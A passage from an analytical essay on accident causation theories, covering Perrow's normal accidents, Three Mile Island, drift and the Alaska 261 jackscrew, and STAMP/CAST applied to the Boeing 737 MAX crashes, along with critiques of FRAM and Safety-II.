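3. If the system is *interactively complex*, two or more failures, perhaps all of them small, can combine in a way that nobody anticipated. The combination can defeat the safeguards and baffle the operators.
4. If the system is also *tightly coupled*, the trouble spreads before anyone can understand it and step in.
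5. A system with both properties will therefore have some accidents of this kind, however well people run it.

Perrow calls these system accidents, or normal accidents. They are normal in that they result from the system's own properties, although they may be very rare.

The third premise rests partly on the number of possible combinations of parts. Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves, and a thousand valves form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Engineers can ignore most of these combinations because most valves do not affect one another, but in an interactively complex system they often do not know which ones they can ignore. Perrow lists features that hide the connections between parts, such as close spacing, components shared by several subsystems, feedback loops, and gauges that measure a condition only indirectly. For example, a chemical plant may use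 waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage, so a fault in the later stage can disrupt the earlier one.

Coupling is a separate matter. In a tightly coupled system the steps cannot wait, their order is fixed, and the only substitutes are those that the designers provided. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find another teacher for a course or reverse a bad decision next term. The two properties give Perrow's grid:

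| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, continuous production of bread or drugs | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, welfare agencies |

"Linear" here means that the parts affect one another in an expected and visible order. The ten-line grid is linear because an engineer can work out the whole collapse on paper. It is also tightly coupled, so the engineer may understand the collapse too late to stop it. A dam collapse is likewise easy to understand but impossible to stop once it starts. Perrow calls such cases *component failure accidents*, and he considers them preventable and far more common than system accidents.

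Systems in the top right cell are also hard to manage. Their fast, fixed processes require central command, because only the people at the top can see the whole system. But operators on the spot also need discretion, because only they can make sense of odd combinations of small faults. Perrow found no clear way to have both without an expensive redesign.

The conclusion that some accidents are inevitable leaves open how often they will happen, because any accident with a constant chance above zero will happen eventually. Over thirty years, seventy reactors have an 88% chance of at least one accident if the chance is one in a thousand per reactor per year, and a 0.2% chance if it is one in a million. Perrow wanted society to abandon, scale back or redesign the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe, and that recommendation depends on the rate of accidents as well as the damage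 they do. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow (1981) counted at least sixteen earlier serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants and expected about sixteen more in the next 400 reactor-years, or one every 25 reactor-years.

### Three Mile Island

The reactor had two water circuits. The primary circuit carried heat away from the core under high pressure. It passed the heat to the secondary circuit, where water turned to steam and drove the turbine. *Book Review*, a university course's guide to Perrow's book, describes how the accident began on 28 March 1979:

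1. About a cup of water leaked from seals in the equipment that purified the secondary water. This probably caused a false signal, which stopped the pumps in that circuit, and the turbine shut down.
2. Emergency pumps started, but they were pumping against closed valves. Maintenance staff had shut the valves two days earlier, and a repair tag covered one of the two lights that could have alerted the operators. They found the problem eight minutes later.
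3. With no outlet for the heat, pressure in the primary circuit rose. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and control rods stopped the chain reaction, although the fuel went on producing heat.
4. The relief valve should have closed again once the pressure fell, but it stuck open.
5. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

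All of this took thirteen seconds. Over the next 140 minutes, 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped through the open valve.

High-pressure pumps meanwhile injected fresh water, which was the right response. But the operators also had to watch the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam to absorb shocks. If it fills with water ("goes solid"), a shock can burst pipes. The level in the tank was rising, so the operators cut back the injection, as they had been trained to do. The level was misleading because steam forming in the core was pushing water into the tank while the core ran short of water. No gauge measured the water in the core directly.

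More than half of the core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel later exploded inside the containment building and raised the pressure to about half of what the building could withstand. An operator testified that they had dismissed the spike as a probable instrument fault, which was reasonable because other instruments were faulty.

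The presidential commission named the operators' actions as the major cause. Those actions pass the but-for test, since the core would probably have stayed covered if the operators had not cut back injection. Perrow replies that they had to decide whether to cut back before they could know it was the wrong decision. He counts four failures: the secondary circuit, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light. Each would have been easy to handle alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a new safety device that the plant had installed after an earlier failure of the same relief valve.

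### Was it a normal accident?

Hopkins (2001) argues in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* that the accident was not "normal" and that management failures explain it, especially failures to pass on information. The events before the accident give this explanation a good deal of support.

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the injection. The plant was running at only about 9% of capacity, and they found the open valve before the core was damaged. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, investigated and proposed warning all similar plants. His superiors took up the proposal, but it stalled for months in the customer service department. A colleague finally asked the department's manager about it at a water cooler, could not interpret the offhand answer, and let the matter drop. Separately,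 Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at another utility, had described almost the whole sequence in a report that reached the regulator in 1977 and the manufacturer in 1978. *On the Edge* (Marcus and Nichols, 1999) even lists the earlier events in Ohio and Switzerland as exact replicas of the accident.

Perrow knew all this and drew the opposite conclusion. Utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and the regulator had no reasonable system for analysing them, so a warning that stands out afterwards was one of thousands at the time. During the accident, so many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off. The proposed warning was not obviously right either, since some of the manufacturer's own experts feared that leaving the injection on would make the pressuriser go solid (fill completely with water). The company sent out the new instructions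 after the accident, but several months later they proved dangerous at another plant, and the company revised them to be closer to the old ones.

That last episode is Perrow's best evidence, because it shows that even a known accident did not yield a safe general rule. But he also claimed that normal accidents are unforeseeable, and Michelson had foreseen this one. Perrow can still argue that an organisation cannot act on every warning it receives, but that is a claim about management and attention, the subjects Hopkins focuses on.

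Perrow's leading example is not a pure system accident by his own standard. He writes that in the purest system accident "no one did anything seriously wrong", but he also reports that people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, and that the plant had taken three auxiliary pumps out of service in violation of federal rules. He could reply that better management would only have delayed an accident, but one accident cannot establish that.

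Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that the theory covers very few accidents and that its concepts are badly defined. Perrow largely concedes the first point, saying that the Challenger explosion, the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not truly system accidents because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. Hopkins also suspects that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and points out that explaining accidents by management failure does this equally well.

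The vague concepts make the theory hard to test. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* identifies two difficulties. First, a plant that has run for any length of time without a normal accident may still have one tomorrow. Second, whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. The Three Mile Island accident came from an unexpected combination of faults if the system is the control room, but it looks more like the result of a neglected memo if the system includes the manufacturer's offices.

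A claim about rates would avoid the first difficulty. Researchers could score systems for complexity and coupling before looking at their accidents, then check whether the high-scoring systems have more multiple-failure accidents for the same amount of activity. They would also need to study systems that had no accidents. Perrow himself complains that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident never look at the plants that had A and B and no accident, and the same complaint applies to a theory built on a collection of accidents.

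### Organisations that seldom fail

A group of researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied *high-reliability organisations*, such as aircraft carriers and American air traffic control, which do dangerous work with very few disasters. They attributed this safety to agreement that safety matters as much as performance, a culture of reliability that lets people make decisions locally, constant learning from small mishaps, and generous backups. If such organisations are complex and tightly coupled, then good management can prevent the accidents that Perrow called inevitable.

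Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, deny that high reliability organisations are interactively complex and tightly coupled. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it, dividing the airspace into sectors with limited handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. The Berkeley researchers who studied these organisations wrote that people in them know "almost everything technical" about their work, which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity.

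Dulac and colleagues also object to Roberts's test for reliable organisations, which is how often they could have failed catastrophically but did not. Nearly every dangerous business could have failed at any moment, so nearly all of them qualify. A comparison needs accident rates, and the rate for carrier landings is fairly high.

This removes a counterexample to Perrow's theory, but if analysts reclassify a system as loosely coupled whenever it has a good safety record, no safe system can count against the theory. The defence is fair for air traffic control, because anyone can check the spacing between aircraft without knowing the accident figures. Stronger evidence for Perrow comes from the political scientist Scott Sagan, who examined accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, Sagan compared the two theories case by case and found the reliability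 theory inadequate.

Dulac and colleagues, however, disagree with Perrow's pessimism, which depends on the assumption that every safety measure adds complexity. They think he assumes this because he considers only redundancy. Redundancy can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also make a system safer by replacing a hazardous material, removing unnecessary parts or loosening the coupling. Some measures work even if engineers did not foresee the accident, as lifeboats do regardless of why a ship sinks.

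This seems right, and Perrow partly agrees. He notes that most systems that began in the dangerous cell found ways out of it, and that nuclear plants may too. His argument is therefore more useful for identifying where to look for trouble than for predicting what will happen.

### Failure as an emergent property

*The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) treats both safety and failure as emergent properties, which belong to a whole system and depend on how its parts interact. It calls a jet airliner on the ground merely *complicated* because engineers can take it apart and understand it piece by piece. The airliner becomes part of a *complex* system when tired crews from different cultures fly it under changing rules.

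They contrast this view with a "Newtonian" style of investigation, which rests on five assumptions:

- A system fails because a part of it failed.
- Every effect has a cause that investigators can find, and a large effect has a large cause.
- People who know enough and try hard enough can foresee harm.
- Investigators can trace events backwards from the outcome.
- There is one true account, and more facts bring investigators closer to it.

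Their complaint about practice is well founded. They cite an analysis of American aviation accidents from 1999 to 2006 in which investigators blamed the flight crew, at least in large part, in 96% of cases and named people as the sole cause in 81%. But the label is unfair to Newton, because large effects don't need large causes in his physics. Three bodies that attract one another under his laws can move chaotically.

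Some of the paper's claims follow from complexity alone. The collapse of the ten-line grid is a property of the whole, because a cascade needs more than one line, and the collapse can begin when every line is sound. An engineer who knows the lines, their limits and how they share the load can still calculate it exactly. An emergent property cannot be predicted from the parts taken separately, but prediction becomes impossible in practice only if the interactions are also unknown, too numerous or too sensitive to small errors.

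A cause need not be a fault, so it does not follow from the absence of faults that "bad effects can happen with no causes", as the paper claims at one point. Its example is the 1994 shooting down of two Black Hawk helicopters. Scott Snook, who studied the case, looked for faults and could find nobody who had behaved abnormally. But the missiles, the radio procedures and the pilots' expectations were all causes, whether or not anyone deserved criticism for them.

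The claim that events cannot be traced backwards is partly right. In the doubling sequence from the previous section, 0.4 could have come from 0.2 or 0.7, so someone who knows only the latest number cannot recover the one before it. After eight steps, there are 256 possible starting points. But anyone who wrote the numbers down as they appeared can look them up, just as investigators can use a flight recorder to recover what an aircraft did. Investigators permanently lose only what nobody recorded, such as an offhand remark at a water cooler.

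The argument that every account is incomplete comes from Paul Cilliers, the philosopher among the three. A model with everything in it would be a second copy of the system, so any usable model leaves things out. In a nonlinear system, the omitted things interact with the rest, and nobody can be sure in advance how much the omission matters. Even a map of a village leaves things out, so complexity adds only the uncertainty about how much the omissions matter. An incomplete account may still contain no false statements. For example, a report on Three Mile Island can leave things out and still be correct that the relief valve was open for 140 minutes.

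If every account is selective, several can be valid at once. This is easy to accept when the accounts answer different questions, as with the manager, the manufacturer and the regulator of the dairy. Dekker and colleagues go further, denying that there is "one objective reality that is accessible with accurate methods" and saying that no procedure can decide which narrative is correct. They still consider some descriptions better than others, because some give more interesting results, depending on the audience's goals.

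The stronger claim needs an extra premise, which the paper takes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication. The premise is that an observer has access only to its own inputs and outputs, and never to an external world. If true, it applies to a seesaw as much as to an airline, so the argument doesn't depend on the airline's complexity. The premise also makes it hard to criticise a bad report. The paper mentions that others saw the oil company BP's own analysis of the Deepwater Horizon disaster as an attempt to spread the liability. That analysis presumably served its audience's goals very well, so anyone objecting to it has to say that it left out something that happened and that mattered.

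Accounts can also disagree about facts. Perrow reports that Babcock & Wilcox accused the operators at Three Mile Island of not following correct procedure, but he says they did what experts had advised. The training manuals and minutes from the time, rather than a wider variety of narratives, can largely settle that dispute.

### The pull towards the boundary

Perrow's theory describes a system at one moment, while theories of drift describe how a system gets into a dangerous state. Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, proposed the best-known model of drift in 1997, in *Risk management in a dynamic society*. It represents everyday work as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy and workers push it away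 from exhaustion, so unless something pushes back, both pressures move it towards the accident boundary. People also vary how they work from day to day, which lets them discover cheaper and easier methods.

People can easily feel when they are near the boundaries of cost and effort, but they often cannot tell where the accident boundary is until they cross it. To see roughly why, suppose that daily conditions vary along a bell curve, and an accident happens on any day when the variation exceeds the safety margin. With a margin of five standard deviations, an accident happens about once in 9,500 years. With four it happens once in 86 years, and with three, once in two years. A crew that cuts its margin from five standard deviations to four will probably see no accident in a career, but it will see savings every month. To the crew, the lost margin will look wasteful, and giving up the next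 standard deviation may seem justified too.

The sociologist Vaughan found a similar process in her 1996 study of the Challenger launch and called it the *normalisation of deviance*. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, although the design did not allow for such damage. Each time, the shuttle returned safely, and engineers analysed the damage and judged the remaining margin acceptable. They gradually came to expect damage to the seals. On the eve of the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the cold would make the seals less reliable. This went against a series of official judgments that the risk was acceptable, some of which they had helped to make. In Vaughan's account, the managers who approved the launch broke no rules of their own organisation, and the deviance was visible mainly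 to outsiders.

### Alaska Airlines flight 261

*Systems Thinking 1.0 and Systems Thinking 2.0* (Dekker, 2011) gives a detailed example of drift. Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. The aircraft kept its nose level by tilting its tailplane. To tilt it, a motor turned a long screw, called a jackscrew, which drove a nut up or down. The nut's thread carried about 5,000 pounds, and such a thread wears away without enough grease. When the thread failed, the pilots could no longer control the aircraft's pitch.

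When the manufacturer, Douglas, introduced this family of aircraft in the 1960s, it recommended greasing the jackscrew every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval then grew as follows:

| Year | Change | Hours between greasings |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Greasing at every second "B check", an inspection due every 350 hours | 700 |
| 1987 | The industry extends B checks to every 500 hours | 1,000 |
| 1988 | B checks end, and greasing moves to every eighth "A check", due every 125 hours | 1,000 |
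| 1991 | The industry extends A checks to every 150 hours | 1,200 |
| 1994 | A checks move to every 200 hours | 1,600 |
| 1996 | Alaska Airlines switches to greasing every eight months, with no limit on hours | about 2,550 |

After 1985, no single step lengthened the greasing interval by more than 60%, but the final interval was at least seven times the original one. Each change had a sensible reason. Greasing the jackscrew at the original interval could mean taking an aircraft out of service every few weeks. Most of the later increases came from revisions to a whole package of inspections, which also changed the jackscrew's interval. Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators worked out the maintenance guidance, so the changes did not look like one company cutting corners.

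The airline also had a way to catch a worn thread, the *end-play check*, which measures how loosely the nut sits on the screw. Douglas first expected the assembly to last 30,000 hours without this check. After a year of flying, wear was far greater than predicted, and Douglas recommended a check every 3,600 hours. Alaska Airlines did the check at major inspections, which took place every 2,500 hours, more often than Douglas recommended. In 1985 the airline moved the check to every second inspection. This avoided unnecessary work but lengthened the interval to 5,000 hours, almost 40% longer than recommended. The airline later spaced the inspections further apart, which increased the interval between checks to about 6,400 hours in 1988 and 9,550 in 1996.

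Extending the greasing interval and extending the end-play check interval each made the other more dangerous, which someone assessing them separately could easily miss. With greasing due every 350 hours, one missed greasing left the thread without fresh grease for 700 hours. With greasing due every 2,550 hours, it left the thread without fresh grease for 5,100. If end play had been checked every 3,600 hours, as Douglas had recommended, at least one check would have fallen due within that time. Under the 1996 schedule, with 9,550 hours between checks, all 5,100 hours could pass without one. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had adequately greased the jackscrew at the last scheduled opportunity.

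At the aircraft's last end-play check, in 1997, the play measured 0.040 inches, the maximum allowed. The maintenance base had no replacement in stock. The aircraft went back into service six days and several shift changes later, after a second measurement showed less play.

### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

A sceptic can object that "drift" is a pattern people see in past decisions once an accident has shown where they led. Airlines lengthened many maintenance intervals in those years, and most of the parts affected did not fail. Dekker himself notes that flying became steadily safer after deregulation, when the jackscrew intervals grew. Extending an interval after years without trouble is also how a maintenance programme corrects an overcautious first guess, so learning and drift can look identical until an accident happens.

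Dekker asks why the decisions seemed normal at the time, since people who find only foolishness in the past will not recognise the same process in their own work. He stresses that feedback is unbalanced, because a longer interval immediately saves a measurable amount of money, while nobody can easily measure how much it reduces safety. He also cites the manufacturer's statement that it knew of no fatigue failures in 95 million flight hours.

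That statement is weaker support than he suggests. It concerned fatigue in the torque tube, a backup rod inside the jackscrew, but the thread of the nut failed from wear, and Douglas had known since the 1960s that the thread wore faster than predicted. Some people also saw trouble coming before the accident. In 1999 a supervisor at the regulator's Seattle office wrote that, with so few inspectors, the risk of accidents at Alaska Airlines was "heightened". Although Dekker writes that the extensions broke no rules, the investigators found widespread deficiencies in the airline's maintenance programme, including a measuring tool that did not meet the manufacturer's specifications. Drift explains how one missed greasing could become so dangerous, but the accident also required someone to miss it.

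The sceptic's objection is strongest when nobody can say in advance what the limit is, as with an organisation's "safety culture". The jackscrew's wear limit was 0.040 inches, and mechanics could have plotted each aircraft's wear against it for decades before the crash. The plots would have provided evidence of drift if wear rose steadily, or evidence that the longer intervals were safe if it stayed flat. The measurements existed, but nobody recorded or tracked them across the fleet, and the manufacturer had not asked to see them.

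## Accidents as failures of control

The engineer Nancy Leveson, who likened Reason's Swiss cheese model to dominoes, treats accidents as failures of control in her own model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Analysts using STAMP ask what was supposed to keep a system within safe limits and why that control was inadequate. Leveson would call the untracked jackscrew wear at Alaska Airlines a case of missing feedback.

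### Constraints, controllers and process models

A *safety constraint* is a condition that a system must satisfy to avoid a hazard. For example, aircraft in flight must stay a minimum distance apart. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. A chemical plant that leaks toxic gas is therefore in a hazardous state even if the wind blows the gas away from the town. Engineers can't control the wind, so the safety constraint is that the plant must not leak toxic gas.

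*Controllers* enforce the constraints. A controller can be a person, a computer program or an organisation. It influences a process through *control actions* and receives *feedback* about the results. Leveson and Thomas give air traffic control as an example. If airlines chose their own routes and times, too many aircraft would arrive at Heathrow at five in the afternoon, and no airline could solve this by flying its own aircraft well. Safe separation is an emergent property, so a controller above the individual aircraft has to enforce it.

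Controllers form a hierarchy. A regulator constrains a manufacturer through certification rules, the manufacturer constrains the flight software through the software's design, and an airline constrains its pilots through training and procedures. Test results and incident reports are supposed to travel back up the hierarchy. Leveson calls this arrangement a *control structure*, and she uses "control" broadly enough to include insurance, courts and workplace culture.

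Each controller also needs a *process model*, a representation of what it controls. For a pilot, this is a set of beliefs about the aircraft. For software, it consists of stored values and the assumptions programmers built into the code. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) stresses that the model reflects reality imperfectly and may be wrong. A controller with a wrong model can take a dangerous action that would have been right if the model had been accurate.

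Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four ways in which control actions can be unsafe. All four can happen with reverse thrust, which slows an airliner after landing:

1. The controller does not give an action that safety requires. The reversers stay shut after touchdown.
2. The controller gives an action that is unsafe in the circumstances. The reversers open in flight.
3. The controller gives a safe action too early or too late. The reversers open when little runway is left.
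4. The controller stops the action too soon or continues it for too long. The reversers close while the aircraft is still moving fast.

Engineers apply STAMP through two procedures. They use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for hazards before an accident. Analysts choose the losses they want to prevent, identify the hazards that could cause them, draw the control structure, check every control action for the four faults, and write scenarios that explain how each fault could occur. They use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to ask similar questions about an accident that has already happened.

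### When every part meets its specification

A thrust reverser that opens in flight can destroy an aircraft, as happened to a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand in 1991, so designers have good reason to let software block the reversers until the aircraft is on the ground. According to Thomas (2018), the signs of a landing on the Airbus A320 were a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear leg and wheels turning at 72 knots or more.

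In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind, so one side touched down first. The runway was wet, and the wheels slid on the water instead of spinning up. The wheel brakes did not work for four seconds and the thrust reversers did not open for nine, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. It ran off the end, and two people died and 51 were seriously injured.

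The software worked as designed. It kept the thrust reversers shut on the ground because it was meant to prevent them from opening in flight, and its process model still represented the aircraft as airborne. The pilots knew that they had landed, but the design allowed the software to override them.

A pilot's process model can be wrong too. In 2012 a Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The pilots expected the thrust reversers to open as usual, so they increased engine power to stop sooner. The reversers stayed shut, and the engines pushed the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

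Leveson and Thomas also describe a harmless case from Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Once the ferries sailed, the devices disabled the rental cars, which then blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. The devices worked as designed, but their designers had presumably not considered ferries.

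Analysts looking for broken parts would have passed the 6.3-ton load requirement, because nothing about it was broken. They could have seen the danger only by considering the requirement together with a crosswind and a wet runway. Airbus did reduce the required load to 2 tons after the Warsaw accident, so a defender of root causes could fairly describe the remedy as repairing a faulty specification.

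### CAST and the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s with new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by tilting the tailplane. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to lift the nose further when it was already high.

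People soon disagreed about the root cause. MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024) quotes an American congressman, Sam Graves, who said that pilots trained in the United States would have been able to handle both emergencies. Others blamed MCAS and Boeing's design process, or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft. CAST does not require a choice among them. It has five steps:

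1. Define the system, the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it, and establish what happened.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. For each controller, find out what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed right at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or commercial pressure.
5. Recommend changes.

In both accidents, the left angle-of-attack sensor falsely indicated that the nose was much too high. The sensor is a vane that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* notes that the aircraft had two such sensors but that MCAS relied on one. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crews lost control.

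The sensor was not a controller, since it only supplied feedback. For the controllers, the published investigations give roughly the following answers:

| Controller | Constraint to enforce | Process model | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | The nose must not rise too far in manual flight | The angle of attack equals the reading of one sensor | A comparison with the second sensor |
| Pilots | The aircraft must stay under control despite a fault in the tailplane motor | A faulty tailplane motor runs continuously | A sign that MCAS was acting, and a working alert that the sensors disagreed |
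| Boeing | No likely fault may lead to a crash | Crews would recognise a false MCAS activation and correct it within seconds | Simulator tests that combined a false sensor reading with the alarms it set off |
| FAA | No unsafe design may enter service | MCAS was a modest addition to a familiar aircraft | A complete account of how powerful MCAS had become |

*Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (Rose, 2024) applies CAST to both accidents and identifies the detail on which the pilots' row depends. The safety assessment relied on a written assumption that crews would recognise continuous, unintended nose-down movement of the tailplane as a "runaway" and follow the runaway checklist, and on an unwritten assumption that a false MCAS activation would always look like this. But MCAS moved the tailplane by up to 2.5 degrees and stopped. The pilots could reverse the movement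 with switches on their control columns, after which MCAS paused for five seconds before it could start again. The checklist was for movement that "occurs continuously", so a crew who knew it well had reason to think they had a different problem.

The pilots' corrections were also part of a feedback loop. Suppose MCAS tilts the tailplane by 2.5 degrees each time it activates and the pilot reverses 2 degrees. Each round leaves the tailplane half a degree further in the nose-down direction, so after five rounds the error equals one uncorrected activation, even though the pilot responded every time. Meanwhile, the false reading set off other alarms, including one that shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall.

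A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault the evening before. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the tailplane motor and landed safely. They did not record switching off the motor in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know that this had worked.

Boeing's assumption about pilots also influenced the hardware. Under the industry's guidelines, engineers rate the severity of a failure partly by how they expect the crew to respond, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. If they expect the crew to cope, they can accept a single sensor, which makes it more likely that the crew will have to. The final report on the Lion Air accident, which Rose quotes, found that the reliance on one sensor "met all certification requirements". Boeing also had a commercial reason to assume that crews would cope. A case study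 from the University of Michigan's Ford School explains that the company wanted to sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international review, the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments through unconnected groups, which made it hard for anyone there to see what the whole function could do.

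After the first accident, the FAA did receive strong feedback. In an emergency directive, it told pilots to use the runaway procedure, and in an internal analysis it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody changed MCAS. The MAX kept flying until after the second accident. The Ethiopian crew switched off the tailplane motor, but at their speed the manual wheel was too hard to turn. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

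CAST's term "missing feedback" is too mild for parts of this case, because it covers both a comparison that nobody designed and information that somebody withheld. In a simulator session in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, so the company had evidence against its assumption that crews would react in about four. In January 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with American prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system, although a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. A control diagram shows where information failed to arrive, but not whether the reason was an oversight, a bad procedure or a lie, which matters a lot for deciding what to do next.

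CAST does not solve the stopping problem either. The table ends with the FAA, but an analyst could add rows for Congress, which had encouraged the agency to delegate, and for the airlines, which had wanted to save on training. The advantage over naming a root cause is that extending the analysis adds to the earlier findings instead of replacing them.

Rose concludes that the aviation industry's guidelines for assessing safety take too little account of human behaviour, offer no systematic way to find hidden assumptions, give little guidance on accidents without component failures, and handle circular causes poorly. Rose then applies STPA to the same aircraft systems and finds that it helps with all four weaknesses. Leveson supervised the thesis, and the accidents had already been explained when the analysis began, so this is much weaker evidence for STPA than a prediction would have been.

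### AcciMap and FRAM

AcciMap, another of Rasmussen's ideas, is a diagram with several layers. Physical events and the actions of people on the spot go at the bottom, the decisions of companies above them, and governments and regulators at the top, with arrows from each factor to whatever it contributed to. In the version Hopkins used for the 1998 gas explosion at Longford in Australia, each arrow means that the higher event was a but-for cause of the lower one. An AcciMap of the MAX accidents would fit on a page, but most of its arrows would point downward, so the loop between the pilots and MCAS would be easy to miss.

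The psychologist Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). A FRAM diagram shows each activity in a piece of work as a hexagon whose corners stand for the activity's input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and control. Lines connect the corners of different hexagons. In FRAM, a cause is a combination of ordinary variations. People constantly adjust their work because time and materials are short, and the adjustments usually help. Occasionally several of them coincide and amplify one another, which Hollnagel calls *functional resonance*.

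A hospital pharmacy might send the medicines up ten minutes early on a busy day, while the nurse starts her round ten minutes late to finish a handover. Either adjustment alone is harmless, but together they leave the trolley unattended for twenty minutes, long enough for a hurried colleague to take the wrong box. An investigator using STAMP would ask who was supposed to make sure somebody watched the trolley, while one using FRAM would ask why both adjustments made sense and why they had worked on every previous day.

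### Leveson's objections

Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) criticises both FRAM and the wider programme behind it, Hollnagel's Safety-II, which studies why work usually goes right. Her main technical objection is that FRAM describes a system without analysing it. FRAM's hexagons closely resemble an engineering notation from the 1960s, and she knew of no procedure for deriving hazards from a finished diagram. Checking every possible state is infeasible for large systems. Her group specified an aircraft collision-avoidance system and calculated that it had at least 10⁴⁰ states.

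She also argues that FRAM does what Hollnagel warns against, because it breaks a system into functions joined by known links, whereas accidents often come from links that nobody knew about. She finds its notion of a cause too narrow as well. If a car's brakes leak fluid and the car hits something, nobody's adjustment to everyday conditions explains the crash. Finally, she objects that Hollnagel calls the results of resonance "noncausal" just after naming their cause, the variability of people's work. Leveson is right about this, for the same reason that Dekker and his colleagues were wrong to write of effects without causes.

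Other parts of her case are weaker. She acknowledges that she has no experience with FRAM, and worked only from two of Hollnagel's books. She says she looked for a published example of its use on a complex real system and found none, but Rogier Woltjer and Hollnagel had used it in 2007 to analyse the Alaska Airlines crash. Their analysis also counts against her complaint that the method is only about people, since a worn thread was central to the accident.

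Her objection that nobody can analyse a FRAM diagram has an answer too. *Complexity for complexity* (Ale and Slater, 2023) describes how analysts can turn the diagram into a network of conditional probabilities and run it to see what emerges. Someone still has to supply the probabilities, which is difficult for human work.

Ale and Slater agree with Leveson, though, that Safety-II never properly defines "going right". They describe a mechanic who dropped the bolts of a cockpit window and replaced them with bolts that were slightly too thin. The repair counted as a success because he finished the job, until the window blew out in flight. One could also call the flight a success, since the aircraft landed and nobody died.

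Leveson also rejects complexity theory as a basis for safety engineering. She argues that it suits natural systems such as the weather, whose parts organise themselves by laws that we do not fully understand. An aircraft does not reorganise itself in flight, and engineers know its design. They can usually predict the emergent properties of designed systems, such as how many flights an airspace can handle. She thinks that most organisations, including regulators and company management, are also designed systems.

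The ten-line grid supports her, because anyone who knows the rules can calculate its collapse. The jackscrew is a better case for her opponents. The interval of 2,550 hours between greasings resulted from a series of separate decisions over a decade rather than from anyone's design. This is the kind of process Dekker and colleagues mean when they call an airliner in service part of a complex system.

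Leveson's earlier writing also makes the distinction less sharp. *Accident analysis and systems thinking*, a blog post on her work, quotes her original paper on STAMP, which describes a system as a process that keeps adapting to its surroundings and "is not a static design". If so, the official control structure may be out of date by the time of an accident, and an analyst has to find out how people really work before drawing it. Studying everyday adjustments is a good way to do that, whether or not one accepts resonance as an explanation.

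### Testing the methods

Leveson and Thomas write that STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost, in every comparison. They add that in some cases only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. Their handbook gives no figures and refers readers to workshop presentations. A longer list of scenarios is also not necessarily better, since a method could catch every real cause simply by flagging everything.

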